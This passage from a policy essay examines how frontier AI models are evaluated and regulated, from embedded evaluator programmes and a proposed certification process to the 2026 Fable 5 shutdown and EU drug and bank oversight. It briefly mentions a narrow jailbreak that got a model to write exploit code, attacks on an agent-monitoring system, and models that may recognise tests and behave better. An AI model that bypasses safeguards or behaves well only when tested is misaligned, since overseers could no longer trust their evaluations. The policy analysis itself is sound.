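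Anthropic plans to give evaluators three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, is at this level. Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. METR has the third and highest level of access.

METR has also shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support the section's conclusion. One problem was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access five months later. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI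 companies give it free access to their models. It therefore does not risk losing a fee when it criticises a company, but it could not do this work if the companies withdrew that access.

OpenAI began with a narrower programme. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Each evaluator can see some of the models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on its task. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

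Critics say this access falls far short of an employee's. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

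*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, and the limits on conversations may be the most serious shortcoming. Some of PIP's employees knew about the industrial gel when the auditors visited, and a private conversation with one of them might have exposed it years earlier.

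Even limited access can be valuable. METR's *Updates* reports that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its agents and found several new weaknesses. But when access is voluntary, a company can refuse it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

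The six companies that signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) promised to appoint external auditors, but the accord does not specify the terms. OpenAI already says that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. A company may therefore be able to fulfil much of its promise using evaluators it selected and questions it negotiated with them.

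### Who chooses, pays and decides

The table compares the AI schemes with the European device system. An evaluator marked "No" in the last column can still influence a release by publishing its findings.

| Scheme | Who picks the evaluator? | Who pays? | What may it see? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified body | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Design file, clinical data and factory | Yes, by refusing a certificate |
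| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | All material reasonably necessary | No |
| California's SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Usually the developer | What the two sides agree | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with exceptions | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR so far | No |
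| OpenAI's pilot | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | Selected models, data and staff | No |
| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | Largely up to the company | No |

In every row, the company being examined chooses its examiner. A government could instead apply the lessons of Gujarat and PIP without employing all the testers itself. It could accredit private evaluators, assign one to each model and pay them from a levy on developers. The evaluator would send its full report to the authority and the developer at the same time, and the authority would decide on the release.

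The main difficulty is the shortage of evaluators to assign. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and strict rules on past ties to developers could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. Developers would also have to show their secrets to an organisation they had not chosen. An authority could start with a short list of evaluators and let a developer object to one that works closely with a competitor.

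Evaluators' work should be easier to recheck for AI models than for medical devices, because a second team can run the same tests on an exact copy of the model. The authority could also record a digital fingerprint of the weights the evaluator tested. If inspectors could then make unannounced checks that the developer's servers run the same weights, the developer would find it much harder to show auditors one product and sell customers another, as PIP did.

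## Running the review: evidence, deadlines, decisions and appeals

Even an authority with competent evaluators and the power to refuse a model needs a procedure. Without one, a developer can't know what it has to prove or how long it will wait, and outsiders can't tell a careful refusal from an arbitrary one. Regulators of medicines and aircraft have refined their procedures over decades, but in June 2026 the US government took a frontier model off the market with almost none.

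### How the FDA and FAA stage their reviews

A drug company begins with laboratory studies of dose and toxicity. Before testing the drug on people, it sends its trial plan to the FDA, which has up to 30 days to review it. The trials then run in phases, usually three before approval, and the company uses the results of each phase to design the next. According to *Certified Safe*, a phase can take from a few months to four years. After the pre-approval trials, the company files its full results for the FDA's final review.

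The FAA and the manufacturer first agree on a list of requirements called the certification basis. The requirements come mostly from published federal rules and can be extremely precise. For example, once a two-engine airliner is 400 feet above the runway, it must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. Its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. If a design has features the rules do not cover, the FAA adds "special conditions". The Airbus A380 had 32, including one for the stairways between its decks. The manufacturer plans a test for every item while it is building the prototypes, so the planning adds little delay.

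The FDA's approach suits products whose effects nobody can predict from the design, because a small early trial limits the harm, while the FAA's suits products whose engineers already know what makes them fail. Frontier models seem closer to drugs in this respect, yet *Certified Safe* borrows mainly from the FAA, partly because of the timetable. Training a model takes several months, which the regulator and developer can use to agree on tests. This is a good reason to copy the FAA's schedule, but it doesn't give an AI regulator the engineering knowledge behind a figure like 1.2%. For models that stay on the developer's servers, the regulator could also copy the FDA and limit the first release to a small number of users.

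### From early notice to the test plan

*Certified Safe* imagines a Federal AI Administration that would oversee a model through five phases, with a gate at the end of each. Suppose Alder, the invented company with three models, is planning a new flagship. It would first talk informally to the regulator about the design and release date, then report how much compute it intends to use. If the planned compute exceeded 10²⁶ operations, Alder would enter the formal process. The regulator would have some discretion just below that threshold, for instance if the design was unusual.

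Alder would next apply for its Training Authorization. It would have to describe its plans and security measures and predict the model's abilities at several points during training. A board of officials and independent machine-learning experts would check the application.

The predictions are the most original part. Developers routinely save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and can test each one. Alder would have to predict a range for the score at each checkpoint. If a score fell outside its range, Alder would have to revise its later predictions and perhaps tighten security. The board could pause training in an extreme case, such as a model that matched the world's best after only a third of its training. Alder would have reason to predict honestly, because forecasting too high would mean paying for unnecessary precautions, and forecasting too low could lead to a pause.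 A wrong forecast would still be useful, because it would show that everyone understood the model less well than they thought.

During training, the regulator would write the certification basis and Alder would write a plan with an experiment for each requirement. *Certified Safe* calls for a comprehensive list of requirements, each specific and possible to demonstrate, but these aims conflict. A requirement that the model fail 99% of a secret set of 500 hacking tasks with its safeguards on is specific and testable, but a model could meet it and still help someone make a biological weapon. "The model must not materially help an attacker" covers far more, but two honest testers could disagree about whether a model meets it. *Certified Safe* suggests relying more on broad principles while regulators are still learning. That is probably unavoidable, though it gives officials more discretion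 and makes appeals more important.

Alder's checkpoints might also reveal an ability nobody planned for, such as using the internet without help. The regulator could then add a special condition, but the law should allow this only for new discoveries. Otherwise, Alder could never be sure the list was final.

### From evidence to a decision

Testers need a version of the model without its filters, and each extra copy gives thieves another target. Running the tests on Alder's servers avoids moving the weights, but Alder may see the secret questions. To keep the questions secret, the tests could run at a government site, but Alder would then have to send the weights there. *Certified Safe* would grade data centres by the attackers they could withstand, up to foreign states' hacking agencies, and a regulator could hold its own testing site to the same standard.

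Alder would then submit its evidence. A company that badly wants approval may falsify results or leave out unfavorable ones, so the regulator needs the records of every run, not just a summary. Otherwise Alder could run a test 20 times and report only the best result. Independent evaluators would repeat a sample of Alder's experiments and add secret ones of their own, with the model's safeguards on and off.

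The regulator could approve the model, reject it, or approve it with conditions. Under *Certified Safe*, an approved model would get a "deployment card" listing the conditions for its release and instructions for keeping it safe afterwards. The conditions might allow Alder to sell access through its own servers but not to publish the weights, or might limit the hacking features to vetted security firms. Conditional approval would probably be the most common outcome for a powerful model, because regulators seldom have to choose between full release and none.

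When the FDA will not approve a drug in its present form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the deficiencies. The company can then fix them and resubmit, or ask for a hearing. The agency began publishing these letters in 2025. An AI regulator could similarly name the requirement that the model failed, give the result and explain what would change the decision. Alder could appeal first to experts who had taken no part in the review and then to a court. The refusal should stand during the appeal, at least for open weights, because publication can't be undone if the appeal fails.

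A certification scheme also needs a rule for what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Under the 1938 drug law, the FDA had 60 days to object to a new drug, and if it did nothing the company could sell it. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer who kept thalidomide off the American market, extended her review by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more data. In 1962 Congress gave the agency 180 days and required its approval before any sale. Automatic approval puts reviewers under pressure to find faults quickly, but requiring their approval lets them stall. For AI, a compromise is possible because developers can release a model in stages.

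The timetable below is an illustration. Its 30-day review matches the American AI Security Act, and the other periods are invented.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and security plan | Alder | 60 days before training | Training starts later |
| Check of the security plan | Regulator | 30 days | Alder may start training |
| Requirements and test plan | Both | By the end of training | The regulator sets the plan |
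| Evidence | Alder | When ready | The model waits |
| Independent tests and decision | Regulator | 30 days, plus 30 more for written reasons | Alder may serve vetted customers but not publish weights |
| Technical appeal | New panel | 14 days | Alder may go straight to court |

### What a test can establish

A success in a test is strong evidence that a model can do something. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. If the true chance of success is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives a rough upper limit on *p*:

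Highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If Alder's model fails a hacking task in all 300 runs, its true success rate could still be about 1%, and an attacker who tried 1,000 times could then expect about ten successes. If the model succeeds in three of ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%, while 90 successes in 300 runs narrow the range to roughly 25% to 35%. A regulator that sets a limit of 20% therefore needs hundreds of runs to enforce it fairly. Even then, the estimate applies to real attacks only if the test resembles what attackers will do.

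False alarms can also outnumber correct warnings when few models are dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 models in 100 are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. On average, it would flag 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged models would be safe. A bad result should therefore lead to more testing, and developers need a way to challenge it.

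In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Britain's AI Security Institute, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff tried to defeat the model's safeguards. They spent thousands of hours on this in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method of bypassing the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model.

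By 12 June the US government had learned of a new bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The method was narrow rather than universal, so it did not prove the earlier testing wrong. The testers had shown that Fable was hard to misuse, but they could not have shown that no bypass existed.

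Anthropic then ran a second kind of test, to measure what the bypass adds to tools people already have. It asked eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, to produce the exploit demonstration, and all eight could. These results come from the company whose product was at stake, but if they are right, taking Fable offline removed very little danger. Reviewers should make this comparison routinely, but they shouldn't rely on it alone. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, a long series of approvals could add up to a large increase in risk.

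More testing cannot remove every limit:

- A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. *Certified Safe* cites the concern that a model could act nicely during training and destructively afterwards. Testers can make their tasks look like ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use, but a good score on a test that the model recognised proves little.
- People may find new abilities after the tests, for instance through better prompting. Release also brings in many more users, who try things that no tester thought of.
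- Reviewers may run out of time. Anthropic and the government worked closely on the single bypass in the Amazon report, and 19 days still passed between the order and the return of the model with a better filter. A 30-day review that finds several serious problems in its last week has no room for repairs and new tests.

An approval should record what the testers tried, how often they tried it and which version of the model they used. It should state findings that later evidence can correct, such as "No tester found a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours", instead of calling the model "safe".

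### What Executive Order 14409 provides

US officials were testing frontier models well before the summer. Anthropic and OpenAI had given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, access to models before release since 2024. Many other leading developers made similar commitments in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. The institute wanted to keep the testing voluntary because it feared that any formal choke point would become a political tool.

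President Trump's order of 2 June created a more formal system for models with advanced hacking abilities. The order gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and others.

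A developer can then join a voluntary framework. The developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered, give the government access and help officials select "trusted partners", the organisations that will use the model first. The agencies have to protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by their own staff.

Trump's executive order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. Many accounts describe this as a 30-day review before public release, but public release may come later, and the order sets no limit on how much later. It also doesn't require officials to reach a decision by the end of the 30 days. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

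Under section 3(c), none of this can be read as authorising a compulsory licence or preclearance. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not have created such a requirement without a statute. The order does not invoke an existing one, and a new one would have had to come from Congress. Yet by October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the administration's system as de facto licensing. Most of the reasons for that description date from June.

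### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

News reports differ on how long Fable was offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives two weeks, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives about three weeks, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) gives 18 days. Anthropic's dates explain the differences. The controls lasted 18 days, and customers got Fable back the next day. Two weeks fits only the partial return of Mythos 5. The dates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 come from Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), and the order's deadlines come from the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

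| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | White House |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21pm in Washington | Anthropic receives the export-control order and disables both models | Anthropic |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations | Anthropic |
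| 26 June | OpenAI confirms that only vetted organisations will get GPT-5.6 at first | Stratfor |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide | Anthropic |
| 1 August | Deadline for the benchmark and the voluntary framework | Congressional Research Service |
| August | The administration finalises the framework without publishing it | CBS News |
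| 13 October | The framework is still unpublished | Conner |

The order to Anthropic did not use the new system, whose deadline was still seven weeks away. The Commerce Department's letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic, the government had offered only spoken evidence by that evening. Anthropic called the decision a misunderstanding and complied.

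US officials had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but their work had not led to a decision that Anthropic could rely on. Nothing prevented another part of the government from acting three days later on a single report. Even after a formal approval, regulators could still have recalled Fable, and they should be able to do so when new evidence appears. But the approval would have given officials an agreed standard for judging whether the Amazon report was serious enough to justify a recall.

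Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold. It also notes that the government's quarrel with Anthropic made it hard to tell a safety measure from an attack on a company it disliked. In the government's defense, officials had heard that users could bypass the safeguards on an unusually capable hacking model, and that hundreds of millions of people had access to it. They had no statute for such a case and no finished framework. If the danger was as serious as they feared, waiting for complete evidence would have been reckless. This justifies an emergency halt of a few days, but 18 days is harder to justify if, as Anthropic claims, much weaker models could do the same thing.

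The model came back with a new filter that, by Anthropic's measurements, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says that government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which the government had considered inadequate, and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The government issued no known order on GPT-5.6. It asked OpenAI to begin with a limited group of customers whom federal officials had vetted, and OpenAI agreed. A staged release is a sensible precaution, somewhat like the early phases of a drug trial. But a drug trial has a protocol that defines what the researchers will measure and what result would allow the next phase, and no comparable plan for GPT-5.6 is public. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but a competitor had lost its newest product only two weeks earlier.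 The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites both cases as proof that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of preapproval.

Officials have described their role inconsistently. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). About two weeks later, a White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve AI releases. The same CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. Under the order, the government and the developer are supposed to choose those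 organisations together.

### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework could have replaced these improvised decisions with clear rules. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary were still unclear. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration then met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had read it or when companies would start using it.

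The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources, that the framework covers only closed models. According to the report, officials would examine models in secure environments, and the developer's own employees would have only limited use of them during the 30 days. If the leaked details are accurate, the limit on employees would address part of the risk from internal use, which the order does not mention. The exemption for open-source models may reflect the practical difficulty of restricting them, but it is harder to defend because a mistaken release is irreversible only when the weights are open.

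Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that only large companies have seen it. Open-source developers were mostly left out. By early September, federal agencies also faced a lawsuit. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, covers the suit and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy that the government has revealed very little about how it tests models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only.

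The rules may change again. In October Trump set up a task force on AI, which has 120 days to report, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counting from 4 October, the deadline is 1 February 2027. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that the task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, has said the group is considering how the government could check companies' safety claims for itself.

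### Five tests of a fair procedure

American law already has a model for judging systems that require permission before release. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship because an exhibitor could wait too long for a judge's ruling, and because the exhibitor, not the censor, had to go to court. Published thresholds, fixed deadlines, written reasons, an appeal and a clear legal basis are sensible demands of any regulator that can keep a product off the market, even if courts never treat the release of an AI model as speech, as they do a film.

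The US system does not publish its thresholds. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense, complains that the NSA designates models using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". There was also no published standard for how bad a jailbreak had to be before the government would recall a model. After the shutdown, Anthropic proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed standard would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. A regulator could use criteria like these, but it shouldn't let the industry choose the score that triggers a recall.

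The order does a little better on deadlines. Its 30-day limit gives developers some certainty, but it applies only to the government's access before the trusted partners get the model. There is no deadline for the NSA to designate a model or for the move from trusted partners to the public. The order to Anthropic had no published end date.

Anthropic received a letter without specific reasons. A short explanation would have been enough for the company to start a repair or show that the problem was minor. It eventually did both, but only after inferring the government's concern from a report it believed was the basis for the order.

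A developer also has almost no way to appeal. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Export rules allow an appeal within the Commerce Department, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most ordinary judicial review. A court challenge would mainly have to argue that the decision was unconstitutional or that the department exceeded its powers. If the government only asks a developer to wait, as it did with OpenAI, there may be no decision to appeal.

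A president can invite companies to take part in voluntary testing without a new statute, so that part of the order is legally sound. The controls on Fable have a much more doubtful legal basis. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes them as the first known use of export controls of this kind. US rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and the government may have relied on that idea. The difficulty, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is that a user of Fable could at most obtain outputs that did not exist yet, and the Commerce Department had said that such potential access is not a release. The department could instead have put the model on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

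The system does not fully pass any of the five tests. It comes closest on the legal basis for voluntary testing and on the 30-day limit, and does worst on appeals. Despite its complaints, Anthropic wants the government to keep the power to block a model. It asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### How much secrecy is justified

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. The NSA's benchmark may contain unfixed software flaws, and even a list of its tasks could show a foreign intelligence service which attacks worry American officials most. Until a developer repairs a model's safeguards, attackers could follow a letter that describes how to get round them. If the Amazon method had been as dangerous as officials feared, a public explanation on 12 June would have helped attackers.

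The reasons for secrecy apply to test questions and unrepaired weaknesses, but not to the length of the review, the name of the official who decides, the types of danger that count or how to appeal. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a developer has 14 days to object. The government could publish those details and keep the benchmark in a classified annex.

Individual decisions could work similarly. The regulator would publish a short summary, give the full reasons to cleared employees of the developer, and release more once the weakness was repaired or no longer mattered. American courts already have a comparable procedure under a 1980 law, which allows a judge in a criminal trial to let prosecutors replace classified documents with summaries, as long as the defendant can still mount a proper defence. Small developers might have no cleared staff, so the government would need to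 clear outside lawyers and engineers to act for them.

The framework is the wrong thing to keep secret. If Stan is right about who has read it, the secrecy hides the rules from small developers, researchers and the public, but not from the companies with the most to gain from gaming them.

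## Dividing work between central and national authorities: medicines, banks and cars

Even a fair review becomes a burden if a company has to go through it in 27 countries. The European Union faced this problem long before AI, and it divides the work between a central body and national authorities in ways that differ by industry. A single decision on a new cancer drug applies across the EU. Every bank in the euro area needs a licence from the European Central Bank (ECB), but national authorities supervise most of them. A carmaker can submit its design to any member state's authority, and that authority's approval lets it sell the car throughout the EU.

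### A new medicine: one application, one decision

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) in Amsterdam has only about 900 employees. It relies on a network of about 4,500 experts from across the EU, many of whom work for national authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) sets out how they work together.

A company with a new cancer drug must send a single application, with a fee, to the EMA instead of applying country by country. The same goes for biotechnology products and for new drugs against HIV, diabetes and rare diseases. Companies can also choose this route for other drugs that contain a new active substance or are significantly innovative.

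The EMA's committee on human medicines has one member from each member state and a few extra experts. It appoints two members, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, to lead the assessment, and each works with a team that usually comes from their own national authority. The second team checks the first team's work, often by writing its own assessment. The company chooses neither team, whereas a maker of pacemakers chooses its own certifier.

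The committee has 210 days to give its opinion. At least 80 of those days are for analysing the data, unless the two lead experts finish sooner. If the committee asks the company for more information, the clock stops until the answer arrives, so a review often takes more than a year. A drug of major interest to public health can get a faster review of 150 days. The committee can also have a national laboratory test the drug, and it can send national inspectors to the factory without warning. Members try to reach a consensus and vote if they can't, so no single country can block a drug.

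If the opinion is negative, the company has 15 days to ask for a re-examination and 60 days from the opinion to give its reasons. Two new lead experts then take over, and the committee has another 60 days to reconsider.

Legally, the committee only gives advice. The EMA has 15 days to send the opinion to the European Commission, which has another 15 days to draft a decision. Member states then have 22 days to comment in writing. If one of them raises an important new scientific question, the Commission sends the file back to the EMA. Otherwise, the Commission makes the final decision within 15 days of hearing from a committee of member states' representatives. These steps add up to 67 days.

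The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab went through most of these steps. In July 2024 the EMA's committee rejected it because of the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. In November, after a re-examination, the committee backed the drug for a narrower group of patients. The Commission then sent the file back with questions about new safety information, and approved the drug in April 2025.

The Commission very rarely departs from the EMA's opinion, and must explain itself in detail if it does. The two months it takes to decide therefore add little expertise, but they give the decision a firmer legal basis, because EU court rulings dating back to 1958 limit how much discretion lawmakers can hand to an agency. The same limit will apply to any central EU body for AI.

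The Commission's approval is valid in every member state, and its refusal bans the drug in all of them. Each country still decides what it will pay for the drug and whether its health service will cover it, so patients in one country may get a drug years after patients in another, even though the approval came on the same day.

### Who watches the medicine afterwards

National authorities do much of the work after approval. The authority that licensed the factory also checks, on behalf of the whole EU, that the manufacturer keeps following the rules. Companies and national authorities report side effects to a shared European database. If member states seriously disagree about whether a manufacturer complies, the Commission can request a new inspection, with two inspectors from countries outside the dispute.

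A member state can also act alone to suspend the use of a centrally approved drug on its own territory when it urgently needs to protect human health. It has to tell the Commission and the EMA why by the next working day, and the Commission must immediately start an EU-wide review. The suspension can last until that review ends. The Commission can also impose temporary measures across the EU after consulting the EMA.

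Events in March 2021 showed both an advantage and a drawback of leaving countries this freedom. Germany, France, Italy and several other countries paused the use of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. Within days the EMA concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most of these countries resumed vaccination, some with age limits. Denmark dropped the vaccine from its programme. That may have been right for Denmark, which had few infections at the time and other vaccines on order. But seeing neighbouring countries reach opposite conclusions about the same vaccine probably made some people trust it less.

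### When one country leads and the others follow

Most generic drugs take a different route, in which national authorities make the decisions. The rules are in an EU code on medicines, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2004/27/EC* (2004). If one country has already approved the drug, the company can ask others to accept that approval under the mutual recognition procedure. If none has, the company can use the decentralised procedure to apply to several countries at once and choose one to lead.

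In both cases the lead authority writes the assessment, with 90 days to update an earlier report or 120 days to write a new one. The other countries then have 90 days to accept its conclusions, and they may object only if they see a potential serious risk to public health. Finally, each country issues its own approval based on that one assessment.

A disagreement goes first to a coordination group of national authorities, which has 60 days to settle it. Most disputes end there. If the group can't agree, the EMA's committee gives an opinion and the Commission makes a decision that binds all the countries involved. Countries that accepted the original assessment can approve the drug before the dispute is resolved.

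National authorities earn fees for leading these reviews, and companies choose which authority leads, so authorities have a reason to be quick and accommodating. The risk of a lax review is limited because a generic drug copies a medicine that doctors have used for years, and reviewers mainly need to confirm that the copy behaves like the original.

They can still be deceived about that. In 2014 French inspectors visited a site in India where GVK Biosciences, a contract research company, tested generic drugs. They found that staff had manipulated patients' heart traces. Companies had used studies from the site to get approvals in many EU countries. The EMA examined more than 1,000 forms and strengths of these drugs and recommended suspending about 700. One country's inspectors found the problem, but a central body was needed to work out quickly which approvals depended on the site's data.

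### What the 2026 reform changes

The EU has rewritten its medicines law. The Council of member states' governments adopted its position on 28 September 2026, and the European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026). A new regulation will replace the 2004 one, and a new directive will replace the code that covers national approvals. The EU published the texts on 3 December, and they enter into force on 23 December, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). Most of the rules will apply only from December 2028, according to *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*, a Europa Press story in Infosalus.

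The EMA's committee will then have 180 days for its scientific assessment instead of 210. The agency will also keep only two of its five scientific committees for human medicines, the main committee and the one that monitors side effects. The EMA says the simpler structure makes the shorter deadline possible and that the two remaining committees will get more support from outside experts. National experts will still assess the drugs, and the Commission will still decide whether to approve them.

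According to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, one aim is to use medicines assessors more efficiently. Under the old structure, several committees could examine different aspects of the same drug. Merging their work should save time, but the deadline is also shorter, and if national authorities cannot spare enough staff to meet it, the agency may stop the clock on assessments more often.

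The Commission proposed the reform in April 2023, so cutting the assessment by 30 days will have taken more than five and a half years. An AI law that fixed its deadlines and committees in the same way could be out of date long before lawmakers corrected it. They could instead write the main powers into the statute and let the central body adjust the procedure.

### Banks: every licence from the centre, most supervision at home

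Until 2014 each euro country supervised its own banks, and national supervisors had reasons to be lenient. A strict supervisor might force a bank to cut lending to local firms, or reveal that the bank needed a government rescue. If the bank failed, other countries would bear part of the damage.

Just before it took over bank supervision, the ECB examined 130 large banks using a single method. It concluded that they had overvalued their assets by €48 billion, in figures that national authorities had accepted. It also found that 25 of the banks had been short of capital at the end of 2013, by €25 billion in total. Lenient supervisors were not to blame for all of this, because accounting practices and definitions of a bad loan differed between countries.

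Under a 2013 EU regulation, a new bank applies for approval to the authority in its own country. If the bank does not meet the conditions in national law, that authority refuses the application without involving the European Central Bank (ECB). If the bank meets them, the authority sends the ECB a draft approval. The ECB has ten working days to object, extendable once by another ten, and can object only if the bank fails to meet EU conditions. If the ECB does nothing, the approval takes effect. Applications under the 1938 American drug law also took effect if the regulator did nothing, but under the EU regulation a national authority has already examined the application and agreed to it.

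This applies even to a tiny local bank, because a licence from one member state lets a bank offer services throughout the EU. A careless national authority could therefore let an unsound bank into every other member state's market. Only the ECB can withdraw a licence, on its own initiative after consulting the national authority or at that authority's request.

Once a bank is open, who supervises it depends largely on its size. The ECB directly supervises banks that count as "significant", which usually means having more than €30 billion in assets. A smaller bank also qualifies if its assets are at least €5 billion and exceed 20% of its country's annual output. A bank with €8 billion in assets would meet this test in Malta but not in Germany. The three most important banks in each country normally count as significant too, as do some banks with large cross-border business and any that have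 received direct help from the euro area's rescue funds.

In 2025 the list had just over 110 banks, which held more than four-fifths of the system's assets. National authorities supervised the other banks, nearly 2,000 of them.

A joint team supervises each significant bank. Its coordinator works for the ECB and usually comes from outside the bank's home country, and so has less reason to protect a national champion. Most of the other members come from the national authorities of the countries where the bank operates, and they know the local language, law and property market. The team's proposals go to a supervisory board on which every participating country has a seat. The board drafts a decision, which is adopted unless the ECB's Governing Council objects within ten working days. If national authorities disagree with the objection, a mediation panel tries to resolve the matter. A bank can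 ask a separate review board to reconsider a decision and can sue in the EU's courts.

For smaller banks, the national authority follows general instructions from the ECB, which can take over the supervision of any of them if it thinks standards are slipping. Large banks cannot move to national supervision as easily. Landeskreditbank, a development bank owned by the German state of Baden-Württemberg, argued that it was safe enough for German supervision alone. The EU's Court of Justice rejected its case in 2019. The size threshold would have been much less useful if every large bank could have contested it.

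The system's best-known failure came from money laundering checks, which had stayed a national task. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV, a Latvian bank, of making money laundering a pillar of its business, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. The ECB supervised ABLV directly, but it had to instruct the Latvian regulator to freeze the bank's payments because that power existed only in national law. The EU has since created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt, which is due to start supervising about 40 of the riskiest financial firms directly in 2028. A central body can be responsible for a company and still lack the power it needs in a crisis, so it is worth rehearsing an emergency before the law is final.

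### Cars: one approval opens every market

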